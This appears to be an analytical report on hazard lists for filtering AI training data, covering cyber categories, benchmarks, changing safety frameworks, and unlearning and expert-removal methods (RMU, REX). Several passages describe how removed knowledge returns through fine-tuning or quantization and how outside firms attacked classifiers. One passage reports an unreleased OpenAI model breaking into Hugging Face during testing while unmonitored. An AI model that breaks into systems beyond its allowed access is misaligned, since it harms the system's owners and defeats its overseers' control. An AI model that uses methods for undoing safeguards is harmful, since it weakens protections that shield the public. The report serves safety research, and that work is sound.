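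The best-known catalogue of software weaknesses is the Common Weakness Enumeration, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It gives each type of mistake a number and a description, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The catalogue is meant to help programmers avoid these mistakes, so much of the text that uses its terms is advice on writing safe code. A developer who filtered training data by these categories would probably get an assistant that writes more vulnerable software, putting everyone who uses that software at greater risk. Attackers could still use the assistant's general ability to read code.

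MITRE's other catalogue, ATT&CK, sorts attackers' behaviour by purpose, such as gaining higher privileges or moving from one computer to another. Security teams use it to plan what to watch for, so a search for its terms would mostly find writing by defenders. The attackers it describes often use a system's own administration tools. The manuals for those tools don't contain any mention of attacks, and a coding assistant needs to know what is in them to help anyone run a server.

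Anthropic has published the most detailed division by activity, as a guide to what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block. Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of use:

- **Prohibited use** includes developing malware and sabotaging physical equipment.
- **High-risk dual use** includes authorised break-in tests (penetration testing) and exploit development.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other available tools can already find.
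- **Benign use** includes debugging, secure coding and responding to incidents.

This division would be hard to apply to training text. Whether the high-risk activities are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing them and with whose permission. A user's account can provide evidence of this that a document can't. The classifiers should also block malware development but allow people to take malware apart to study it. An article on how a piece of malware works would be useful for both, and the developer would have to put it on one side of the boundary.

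Part of the division also depends on what other developers' models can do. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model could find and allow the rest. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today wouldn't help them because every scanner detects it. Developers can update a classifier to reflect this kind of change after a model is trained, which they can't do with a list used to filter its pretraining data.

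Some entries do correspond to recognisable bodies of text, such as malware source code and detailed technical material on the control systems of power stations or the core of telephone networks. Most programmers never need this material. A little evidence suggests that general skill transfers less well to industrial systems. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, but none of the three Claude models compared with it succeeded. AISI drew no strong conclusion from Opus 5's limited progress there, and missing specialist knowledge is only one possible reason for it.

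### What a multiple-choice test can measure

WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, is a reasonable check on whether using a filter or deleting a module has removed facts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a finished model, and reports much lower scores after those parts are removed.

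Such a score is a poor guide to what the model can do as an agent, which runs programs, reads the results and decides what to try next. An agent that lacks a fact may find it in a manual or discover it by experiment. A model may also answer every question correctly and still lose track of a long operation. The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test for this second problem. It puts a model in a simulated network with monitoring and simulated employees, where the model has to carry out a series of steps that depend on one another and recover from its own errors. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the challenges that Anthropic ran, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5.

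Even among practical tests, the scoring method makes a large difference. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 measurable achievements. When prompted to keep trying, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of these and Opus 5 averaged 10.14, which is less than double. But the number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. A complete exploit needs the whole chain to work, so a moderate gain in the average can produce a very large gain in complete exploits.

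This complicates the paired tests of small models described earlier. Claude Sonnet 5, which is far larger than any model a developer would train for such a test, completed no exploits, though it averaged 4.18 of the 16 achievements. If a developer compares two small models by their complete exploits, both will score zero and the comparison won't show whether the cut had any effect. Partial achievements can reveal differences between less capable models, but very small models may not manage those either. A cyber category therefore needs larger and more expensive trial models than most biological categories do. The developer should also give both models the same training on coding tasks before comparing them, because that training may restore what the filter removed.

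### What defenders would lose

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published machine-checked proofs that Claude had written about 123 open-source libraries. Many of these libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically turned those tests into mathematical statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a program called Rocq can verify them.

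The guarantees cover only 239 entry points, or places where a test feeds data into a library, and they assume a model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Within those limits, they are much stronger than testing, which can only try some of the possible inputs.

Claude had to be able to find flaws in order to write the proofs. A proof that a program never crashes fails if the program can crash, so the model has to find the flaw and fix it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and OpenNET reports that hundreds of bugs were found and fixed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads a common document format.

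The project also shows how a plausible boundary can go wrong. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it allowed every user to search source code for flaws but continued to block searches of compiled programs, the form that a processor runs. Anthropic reasoned that attackers often lack the source code, so searching compiled programs is more commonly an offensive technique. But Claude's proofs are about compiled code, so a developer who used the same reasoning to remove knowledge of compiled programs from pretraining would have damaged one of the most valuable defensive uses yet reported.

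Project Glasswing also illustrates the stakes. Under this programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software, and it also scanned open-source projects itself. Anthropic's public record (2026) shows the progress of that scanning as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
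| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, so most of the candidates are probably real. Many are also serious. In an earlier update, Anthropic reported that reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them.

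However, only about one in eight of the reported flaws has a known fix. Anthropic says that human review limits the number of reports, and maintainers then need time to write a fix. Until users install it, an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw. The 629 fixes are therefore a better measure of the benefit so far than the 37,966 candidates, though the number of fixes should grow as maintainers work through the reports.

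Filtering out a cyber category would take this skill away even from Glasswing's partners. With a module, they could keep it, but programmers without special access would still lose it. One example is a volunteer who maintains a small library and wants to check it before release. Anthropic meant to help people like this when it decided to let all Opus 5 users run searches on source code.

### Reducing cyber skill during training

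Anthropic appears to be the only large developer that has publicly reported trying to limit a released model's cyber skill during training. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber skill without lowering the model's other skills. It did not say whether the experiment had worked or describe the method, which might have involved filtering, changes to the later training on tasks, or something else.

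The available figures don't show whether the efforts had an effect. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and its predecessor Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, according to the news site gentic.news. The site treats the flat score as deliberate. That is possible, because Opus 4.7 was notably better at software engineering, and one would normally expect some of that improvement to carry over. But Opus 4.7 also scored 4.4 points lower on BrowseComp, a test of web search, which Anthropic had no evident reason to weaken, so scores can fall between versions unintentionally. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the efforts, and it has published no such comparison.

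Even on the most favourable reading, the reduction was small in absolute terms, and Opus 4.7 kept nearly all of its predecessor's ability on this test. Anthropic did not rely on the reduction to make the model safe. It released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block prohibited and high-risk requests, and started a Cyber Verification Program through which security professionals can apply for fuller access.

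### A cyber module or control over access

Controlling access after training suits cybersecurity because the boundary between what is allowed and what is blocked keeps moving. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with limits on searching for flaws, and in July it relaxed them for Opus 5 by changing what its classifiers block. Access can also depend on who the user is and whether they have permission to test a system, which account for much of the distinction between attack and defence.

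The safeguards on Opus 5 held up fairly well when outside specialists hired by Anthropic attacked them. One firm spent about 100 hours and completed only one harmful task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. Two other firms completed none. Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

A module would help in situations that classifiers handle badly, such as theft of the public version's weights, because the thief would not get the deleted skill. A module might also make the model more useful to ordinary customers. Classifiers block some harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The developer could reduce that margin if the public version were poor at exploitation. This advantage depends on the separation surviving later training, and no published experiment has shown that it does for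 an agent's practical skill.

On present evidence, a developer of a closed model should rely mainly on access control and treat a cyber module as an experiment. The module should be narrow. Malware source code, detailed accounts of working exploits, and specialist material on industrial and telephone systems are reasonable candidates for it, because a coding assistant can do most of its work without them. Secure coding, descriptions of common weaknesses, networking and operating systems should stay in the core. Professional security testers and the engineers who protect power stations would need the module turned on.

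The developer of an open-weight model can't control access to it after release, so a narrow module is more useful and its failure more serious. Deleting the module would deny an attacker some specialised knowledge, but the model's remaining skill in reading and debugging code could still be dangerous. The developer should test the stripped model as an agent, with search tools and after further training, and keep the weights private if it can still carry out serious attacks.

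## Hazards that appear after the list is closed

A hazard taxonomy has to remain adequate until the developer retires the last model whose training data was sorted with it. Claude 3 Opus learned from text written up to August 2023, and Anthropic retired it in January 2026, 29 months later. Most of GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, and OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in April 2025, 43 months later. Developers choose the training data before the run begins, so these intervals roughly indicate how long a taxonomy must remain adequate. An open-weight model has no retirement date, because people can keep using their copies.

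In that time, researchers may recognise a hazard that the list's authors had never considered, as happened with mirror life. A well-known subject may suddenly matter more, as cyberattack did in 2026. A model may develop a dangerous skill that no particular body of text teaches. Developers may also change which categories they count as hazards, and their published safety frameworks record several such changes.

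### Mirror life as a new subject

Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, Kate Adamala, who had previously worked towards a mirror cell, and 37 other scientists warned in Science that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. These immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies might also be unable to attack it. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least ten years, but they asked their colleagues not to try.

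A list written in early 2024 would probably have left out mirror life. WMDP appeared that March, and mirror life is not among its six biology topics. EleutherAI used those topics for its filter, which it published after the warning in Science. The filter's keywords might still flag some papers on mirror life, but nobody has reported checking. SecureBio's experts included precursors of mirror life in BioTIER in July 2026, 19 months after the warning.

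The damage from such an omission depends on when the relevant text was published, because a model can't learn during training from papers that appear later. A model trained in early 2024 would have learned nothing of the warning, but its core would have learned the underlying chemistry. Chemists had been making mirror-image proteins for years, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as drugs. The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with their article. If the developer reuses its old list for the next model, that model's core will learn both the chemistry and a detailed account of why a mirror organism would be dangerous.

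A better list could have included this hazard. Wired had published an article in 2010 on the possible dangers of mirror-image cells, and a synthetic biologist asked to name hazards for the coming decade might well have mentioned them. An entry defined by activity, such as building self-reproducing cells from non-living parts, would have covered mirror cells even if its author had never heard of them. Such an entry should probably not cover mirror-image proteins in general, because drug chemists need to know about them and a protein can't reproduce by itself.

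### Cyberattack becomes more dangerous

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. Cybersecurity was one of four categories in the first version, published in December 2023, so nobody drawing up a list after that had reason to overlook it. In 2026, however, models became much better at cybersecurity than their developers had expected.

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's next model, Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked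 Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and after running overnight it had produced a complete exploit by morning.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in an impressive model, so an outside estimate is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

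The evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws was weaker. Among 21 organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of the flaws earlier models would have found with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited library that other AI tools had already scanned.

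The UK's AI Security Institute was surprised as well. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says that in April the model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike the earlier network, it has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the typical times and costs.

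| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". But the conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' increased skill than of what a criminal could do with the public version against a defended company.

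Scores rose on other tests too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On hard tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, the rate rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any task in the most difficult group.

OpenAI also underestimated one of its own models. By August 2026, the unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had not expected it to be so capable.

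A developer writing a list, however, mainly needs to know how far off the forecast would have been. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, a developer who extended the trend would have expected that level of skill in about November 2026 instead of April. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval gives May 2027. A list written in the autumn of 2025 and used for 29 months would have had to last until early 2028, well past both dates, so extending the trend would have been enough to justify an entry on exploitation despite the error.

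A developer who judged subjects by what its current models could do would have left exploitation off the list, because as late as March 2026 Anthropic's best public model could hardly do it. The developer could have caught this hazard by asking what models would be able to do by the end of the list's life. OpenAI had already written down the level of skill it feared. One way for a model to count as "Critical" under OpenAI's definition is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. Even listing exploitation in time would have helped only as far as a developer can separate it from ordinary coding.

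### A skill with no text of its own

Listing a hazard helps only if software can find the text that belongs under it. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's cyber skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for it. The UK institute sees the same pattern across the industry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

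The oldest flaw Anthropic describes shows what such a skill can involve. It had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD checked where each reported range ended but not where it began, which was normally harmless. Mythos Preview noticed a second mistake, which would crash the computer only if the same number were both below one limit and above another. These conditions seem contradictory, but both can be met because computers store these numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a comparison between two very distant numbers can come out backwards. An attacker who chose the right starting number could pass both checks and crash the machine remotely.

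Finding the flaw required the public description of how computers exchange data, an understanding of how they store whole numbers, and a willingness to follow an unlikely possibility through the code. The first two are standard material for programmers, but the third can't be learned from any set of documents. The model found the flaw without human guidance, in a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

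Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. This rules out recall of the flaw itself, but security writing may still have taught the model where to look. Their statement about training doesn't exclude that possibility, and neither did Anthropic's similar statement about Opus 5.

The exploits are a further reason for caution, because several used well-documented techniques such as return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of a program's own code. A model that had never read about this technique might have taken longer to invent it, or might have failed. The claim that no distinct body of text teaches the skill is therefore more convincing for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

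Missing text may also matter less as models experiment more, because a model that can make a tool has less need of documents describing it. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier networks.

A better list could not have included the general part of this skill, because the entry would have had to cover programming and careful reasoning. The developer has to look for such skills in the finished model and restrict access if it finds them.

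### Categories that developers drop or redefine

Large developers publish safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability would trigger. These frameworks are the best public record of how developers' views on hazards change, since developers rarely publish their pretraining lists. The frameworks differ from those lists because they cover what a model can do rather than what it reads.

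METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in March 2025 and again in December. The table takes the March positions from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and the December positions from the later edition. It follows Google DeepMind and Anthropic up to December and adds a separate document that OpenAI published in 2026.

| Developer and date | Categories | Change from the previous version |
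|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | First version |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | **Removed:** persuasion. **Split:** nuclear and radiological from CBRN; self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy |
| OpenAI, May 2026 (separate legal document) | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Not a new version of the framework above |
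| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research | First version |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | CBRN; cyber; machine-learning research; deceptive alignment | **Removed:** autonomy. **Added:** deceptive alignment. **Widened:** biosecurity to CBRN |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | **Added:** harmful manipulation. **Widened:** deceptive alignment to misalignment |
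| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse; autonomous replication | First version |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | CBRN; autonomous AI research | **Narrowed:** misuse to CBRN. **Redefined:** replication to AI research |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN; autonomous AI research; cyber operations | Unclear whether cyber is a real addition |

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and deceptive alignment means that it hides this. The last row is uncertain because METR listed cyber operations for Anthropic in December but not in March. Anthropic's 2024 policy already named cyber operations for investigation but set no threshold for them, so METR may simply have read the policy differently.

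In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework for evaluating AI risks for the first time since the original version 16 months earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas. OpenAI said it would address persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", for hazards that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

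The criteria help explain the cuts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and its attention to new threats, such as models that evade safeguards, while others had concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applied only to specific dangers that somebody had named and could measure.

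This objection is stronger against a list for pretraining. If a company leaves a danger out of its framework because nobody can measure it, the company can add it when a good test appears. But by then, a model trained with a list based on the same criteria will already have learned the subject.

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related hazard. Manipulation then returned to OpenAI's documents in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for it and for the whole of CBRN. OpenAI (2026) says this document describes how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. OpenAI may therefore have brought manipulation back more because of regulators than because it changed its mind.

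The reversal on persuasion matters little for a training list, because persuasive writing appears in speeches, advertisements, novels and ordinary arguments, and a filter can't remove it without removing much of the language. Nuclear and radiological knowledge is a more useful example, because software can find much of the relevant text, and GRAM gave nuclear physics its own module. A developer who copied OpenAI's three tracked categories into a training list in the summer of 2025 would have put that knowledge in the core. Less than a year later, OpenAI's legal framework covered it again.

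A developer could have avoided this error by keeping subjects on the list that a framework had recently dropped. This works better with modules than with filtering, because the developer can switch a subject back on if it didn't need to be listed.

### How fast the categories change

The table contains ten changes, leaving out the first versions, OpenAI's separate legal document and the doubtful cyber entry. From each developer's first version to December 2025, the record covers 24 months for OpenAI, 19 for Google DeepMind and 27 for Anthropic, or about 5.8 years altogether. This gives

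rate = number of changes ÷ years covered = 10 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 1.7 changes per framework per year

Four of the ten changes added or removed a whole category (persuasion, autonomy, deceptive alignment and harmful manipulation), which is about 0.7 a year. At these rates, there would be about four changes in 29 months, the time a list for Claude 3 Opus would have had to last, and one or two of them would add or remove a category. Over GPT-4's 43 months, there would be about six changes, including two or three that add or remove a category. The training text for Claude 3 Opus ended in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, so all ten changes came while that model was in preparation or in use.

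The figure of 1.7 changes a year is in one respect too high for a pretraining list, because most of the changes concern persuasion, autonomy or misalignment. These are kinds of behaviour, and a developer can't collect the text that teaches them. Only three changes concern recognisable bodies of knowledge: Google DeepMind's step from biosecurity to CBRN, Anthropic's narrowing of misuse to CBRN, and OpenAI's separation of nuclear and radiological weapons. Counting only these gives about 0.5 a year.

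In another respect, even the higher figure is too low, because the categories are so broad that a new hazard can appear without changing any of them. Mirror life falls under CBRN, and the jump in cyber skill happened within a category that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had listed from the start. A detailed hazard taxonomy would have needed changes in both cases.

The sample is also small, and the developers are not independent, since they read each other's frameworks and answer to some of the same regulators. Counting a split as one change or two is a matter of judgement. Anyone who uses the rate to calculate how broad to make a list should therefore try values from 0.5 to 1.7 a year, and higher ones for a finely divided list.

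Developers expect their frameworks to become outdated. All twelve frameworks that METR examined in December 2025 include provisions for updates. In August 2026, OpenAI set out new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that most of the framework's text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

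## Repairing a wrong boundary after training

By the time a developer learns that its list was wrong, people may already be using the model. The developer can then add back knowledge that it withheld by mistake, which usually takes little work, or try to remove knowledge that it should have withheld, which is harder.

A developer can teach a finished model a subject by training it further on text about that subject, much as during the original training, but no text makes a model unlearn one. The weights that hold the unwanted knowledge also support skills the developer wants to keep, so changing them can damage those skills. Removal is also harder to confirm. A few good answers show that a model has learned a subject, but the developer can confirm removal only by ruling out every way of getting the knowledge back.

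### Giving back a subject that did not need separating

If the subject has its own module, the developer can switch that module on without further training, but still has to test what the model can now do and adjust its refusals and classifiers.

Switching a module on restores everything in it, however. Suppose a virology module also holds ordinary immunology that students need. To restore only the immunology, the developer has to leave the module off and train the core further on the immunology text, which is also how a developer repairs a filtered model.

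For that repair, the developer retrieves the text it removed, mixes in ordinary text so that the model keeps its other knowledge, and continues training. It then repeats the later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, which the new text may have disturbed. The computing needed grows with the number of tokens, so a rough estimate is

cost of repair ≈ cost of original run × (missing tokens + ordinary tokens mixed in) ÷ tokens in original run

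Suppose a training run cost $500 million, and the developer repairs the model by training it further on the missing text mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. If the missing subject made up 0.25% of the tokens, like each subject in GRAM's main experiment, the repair costs about $2.5 million. If an over-broad filter removed 5% of the tokens, it costs about $50 million. Small models cost far less to repair, and recovering a filtered protein model cost $80. A developer should keep the text it filters out, because finding and sorting it again could cost more than the additional training.

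The repaired model may still be worse than one that had the text from the start. EleutherAI found that its filtered models were resistant to fine-tuning, which helps against attackers but also hinders a developer trying to restore the missing knowledge.

### Training the model again

The most thorough way to fix an omission is to add the missing subject to the list, sort the data again and retrain the model from the start. Restarting from a copy saved halfway through training would achieve much less, because text on that subject is scattered through the data and the copy has already learned from some of it. In the token-filtering experiment, filtering also worked much worse when it started late.

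Estimates of what a frontier training run costs in 2026 range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $1.5 billion. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a similar figure for this year's training programmes and forecasts $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, based partly on a consultancy's projections. The $1.5 billion figure comes from a scenario model in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

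Repeating a run costs much less than developing a model, because the developer has already done the experiments that led up to it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final runs behind its released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, including experiments. If 10% to 23% of that went on final runs, all of them together cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion.

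The largest developers could afford to repeat a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, for all purposes, in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a run costing $500 million to $1.5 billion equals five days to two weeks of spending. The delay may matter more than the expense. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a frontier run as taking weeks or months and normally happening once per model generation. Post-training and safety tests follow, and in the meantime the chips can't train the next model.

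Most developers would therefore probably wait and correct the list for the next generation, which adds very little to the cost of a run they already planned. But the current model keeps the knowledge until the developer retires it.

### Unlearning and how it wears off

Unlearning changes the weights of the finished model, which avoids a new training run. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts hazardous text worse. Jin and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the level of guessing, but its score on school mathematics problems also fell, from 85.8% to zero.

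RMU, the unlearning method that Shilov and colleagues had tested on their Wikipedia model, is more careful. It scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text and tries to preserve it on everything else, by minimising

E_hazardous ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_general ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activity at one chosen layer when the model processes token t, and h₀(t) is the same activity before unlearning. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activity in that direction, and α sets the weight given to preserving the activity on general text. E is the average over each kind of text. On Qwen3.5, RMU lowered the biology score to 44.1% and left the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unchanged at 82.4%.

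Jin and colleagues then trained this model on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, as any developer might. They had removed the life-science material from this text, but the biology score still rose back to 78.3%, compared with 84.0% for the original model after the same training. Since the new text contained little or no biology, most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights after RMU. RMU had changed only 3 of the model's 40 layers, which may explain why unrelated training undid it so easily.

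RMU was the most effective of the nine unlearning methods that Jin and colleagues tried, excluding those that wrecked the model. NPO finished with a slightly lower score, 76.0%, but it had initially reduced the score only to 76.4%.

Training on the removed subject restores the knowledge even faster. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used NPO to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, and fine-tuning on part of the books' text reversed this within 10 steps. They also cite research in which quantization, a routine way of saving memory by storing weights less precisely, brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

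Unlearning therefore makes most sense as the last change to a closed model, whose weights outsiders can't train. The developer has to check the model again after any later update, and anyone who steals the weights can probably restore the knowledge.

### Moving the knowledge into parts that can be cut out

REX, which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, gives a finished model something like the removable module it should have had from the start. It works on mixture-of-experts models. In these, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, and the router chooses eight. If x is what enters this part of the layer, the chosen experts together produce

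y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum runs over the eight chosen experts. Despite the name, an expert rarely corresponds to a human field of study, and hazardous biology is mixed with other knowledge across many of them. REX gathers it in six steps.

1. **Copy the experts that matter most.** The developer counts how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text, and subtracts the second frequency from the first. The eight experts with the largest difference in each layer are copied. Without the subtraction, the developer would mostly copy experts that are busy on every kind of text.
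2. **Weaken the originals.** The developer scales down the experts it copied, by half in the Qwen3.5 biology test, so that they compete less with the copies. Setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.
3. **Train the two groups apart.** General text updates only the original experts, and the router may not use the copies on it. Hazardous text may update only the copies. The original experts therefore get no more practice at hazardous biology, and what they know of it fades. (In the Qwen3.5 biology test, the researchers did not train the copies at all and changed only the original experts and the router.)
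4. **Teach the router to tell the texts apart.** This happens during the same training, and the next paragraph explains how.
5. **Cut out the copies and clean up.** Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts that the training never changed, so the developer applies a light round of RMU.
6. **Reattach the copies for post-training, then cut them out again.** The router sends text related to the hazardous subject to the copies, so much of what the model relearns ends up there and leaves with them.

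The router's training in step 4 uses penalties. Let z be the average share of the router's weight that goes to the copies. In the Qwen3.5 biology test, the main penalty was

6 × max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

The penalty is zero when the copies receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The router could still wrongly choose a copy for some general-text tokens even when the average share is small, so a second penalty keeps the copies ranked too low on general text to be selected. In the biology tests on three models, the copies' share on hazardous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

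Jin and colleagues applied REX to Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. The table gives each model's score on WMDP's biology questions.

| State of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, copies cut out, no clean-up | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| REX, after clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the copies attached, then cut | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
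| REX, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone, fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

All the fine-tuning used the same 250 million tokens. On Qwen3.5, REX kept the score 35 points below RMU's. It did less well on Intern-S2, where the score rose back to 55.0% and the model regained about half its original advantage over guessing.

Cutting out the copies removes something specific. Intern-S2's biology score fell to 64.3% when the researchers removed the copies, but stayed at about 79% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen original experts. However, much of the initial drop comes from the clean-up with RMU, and later training tends to undo that part.

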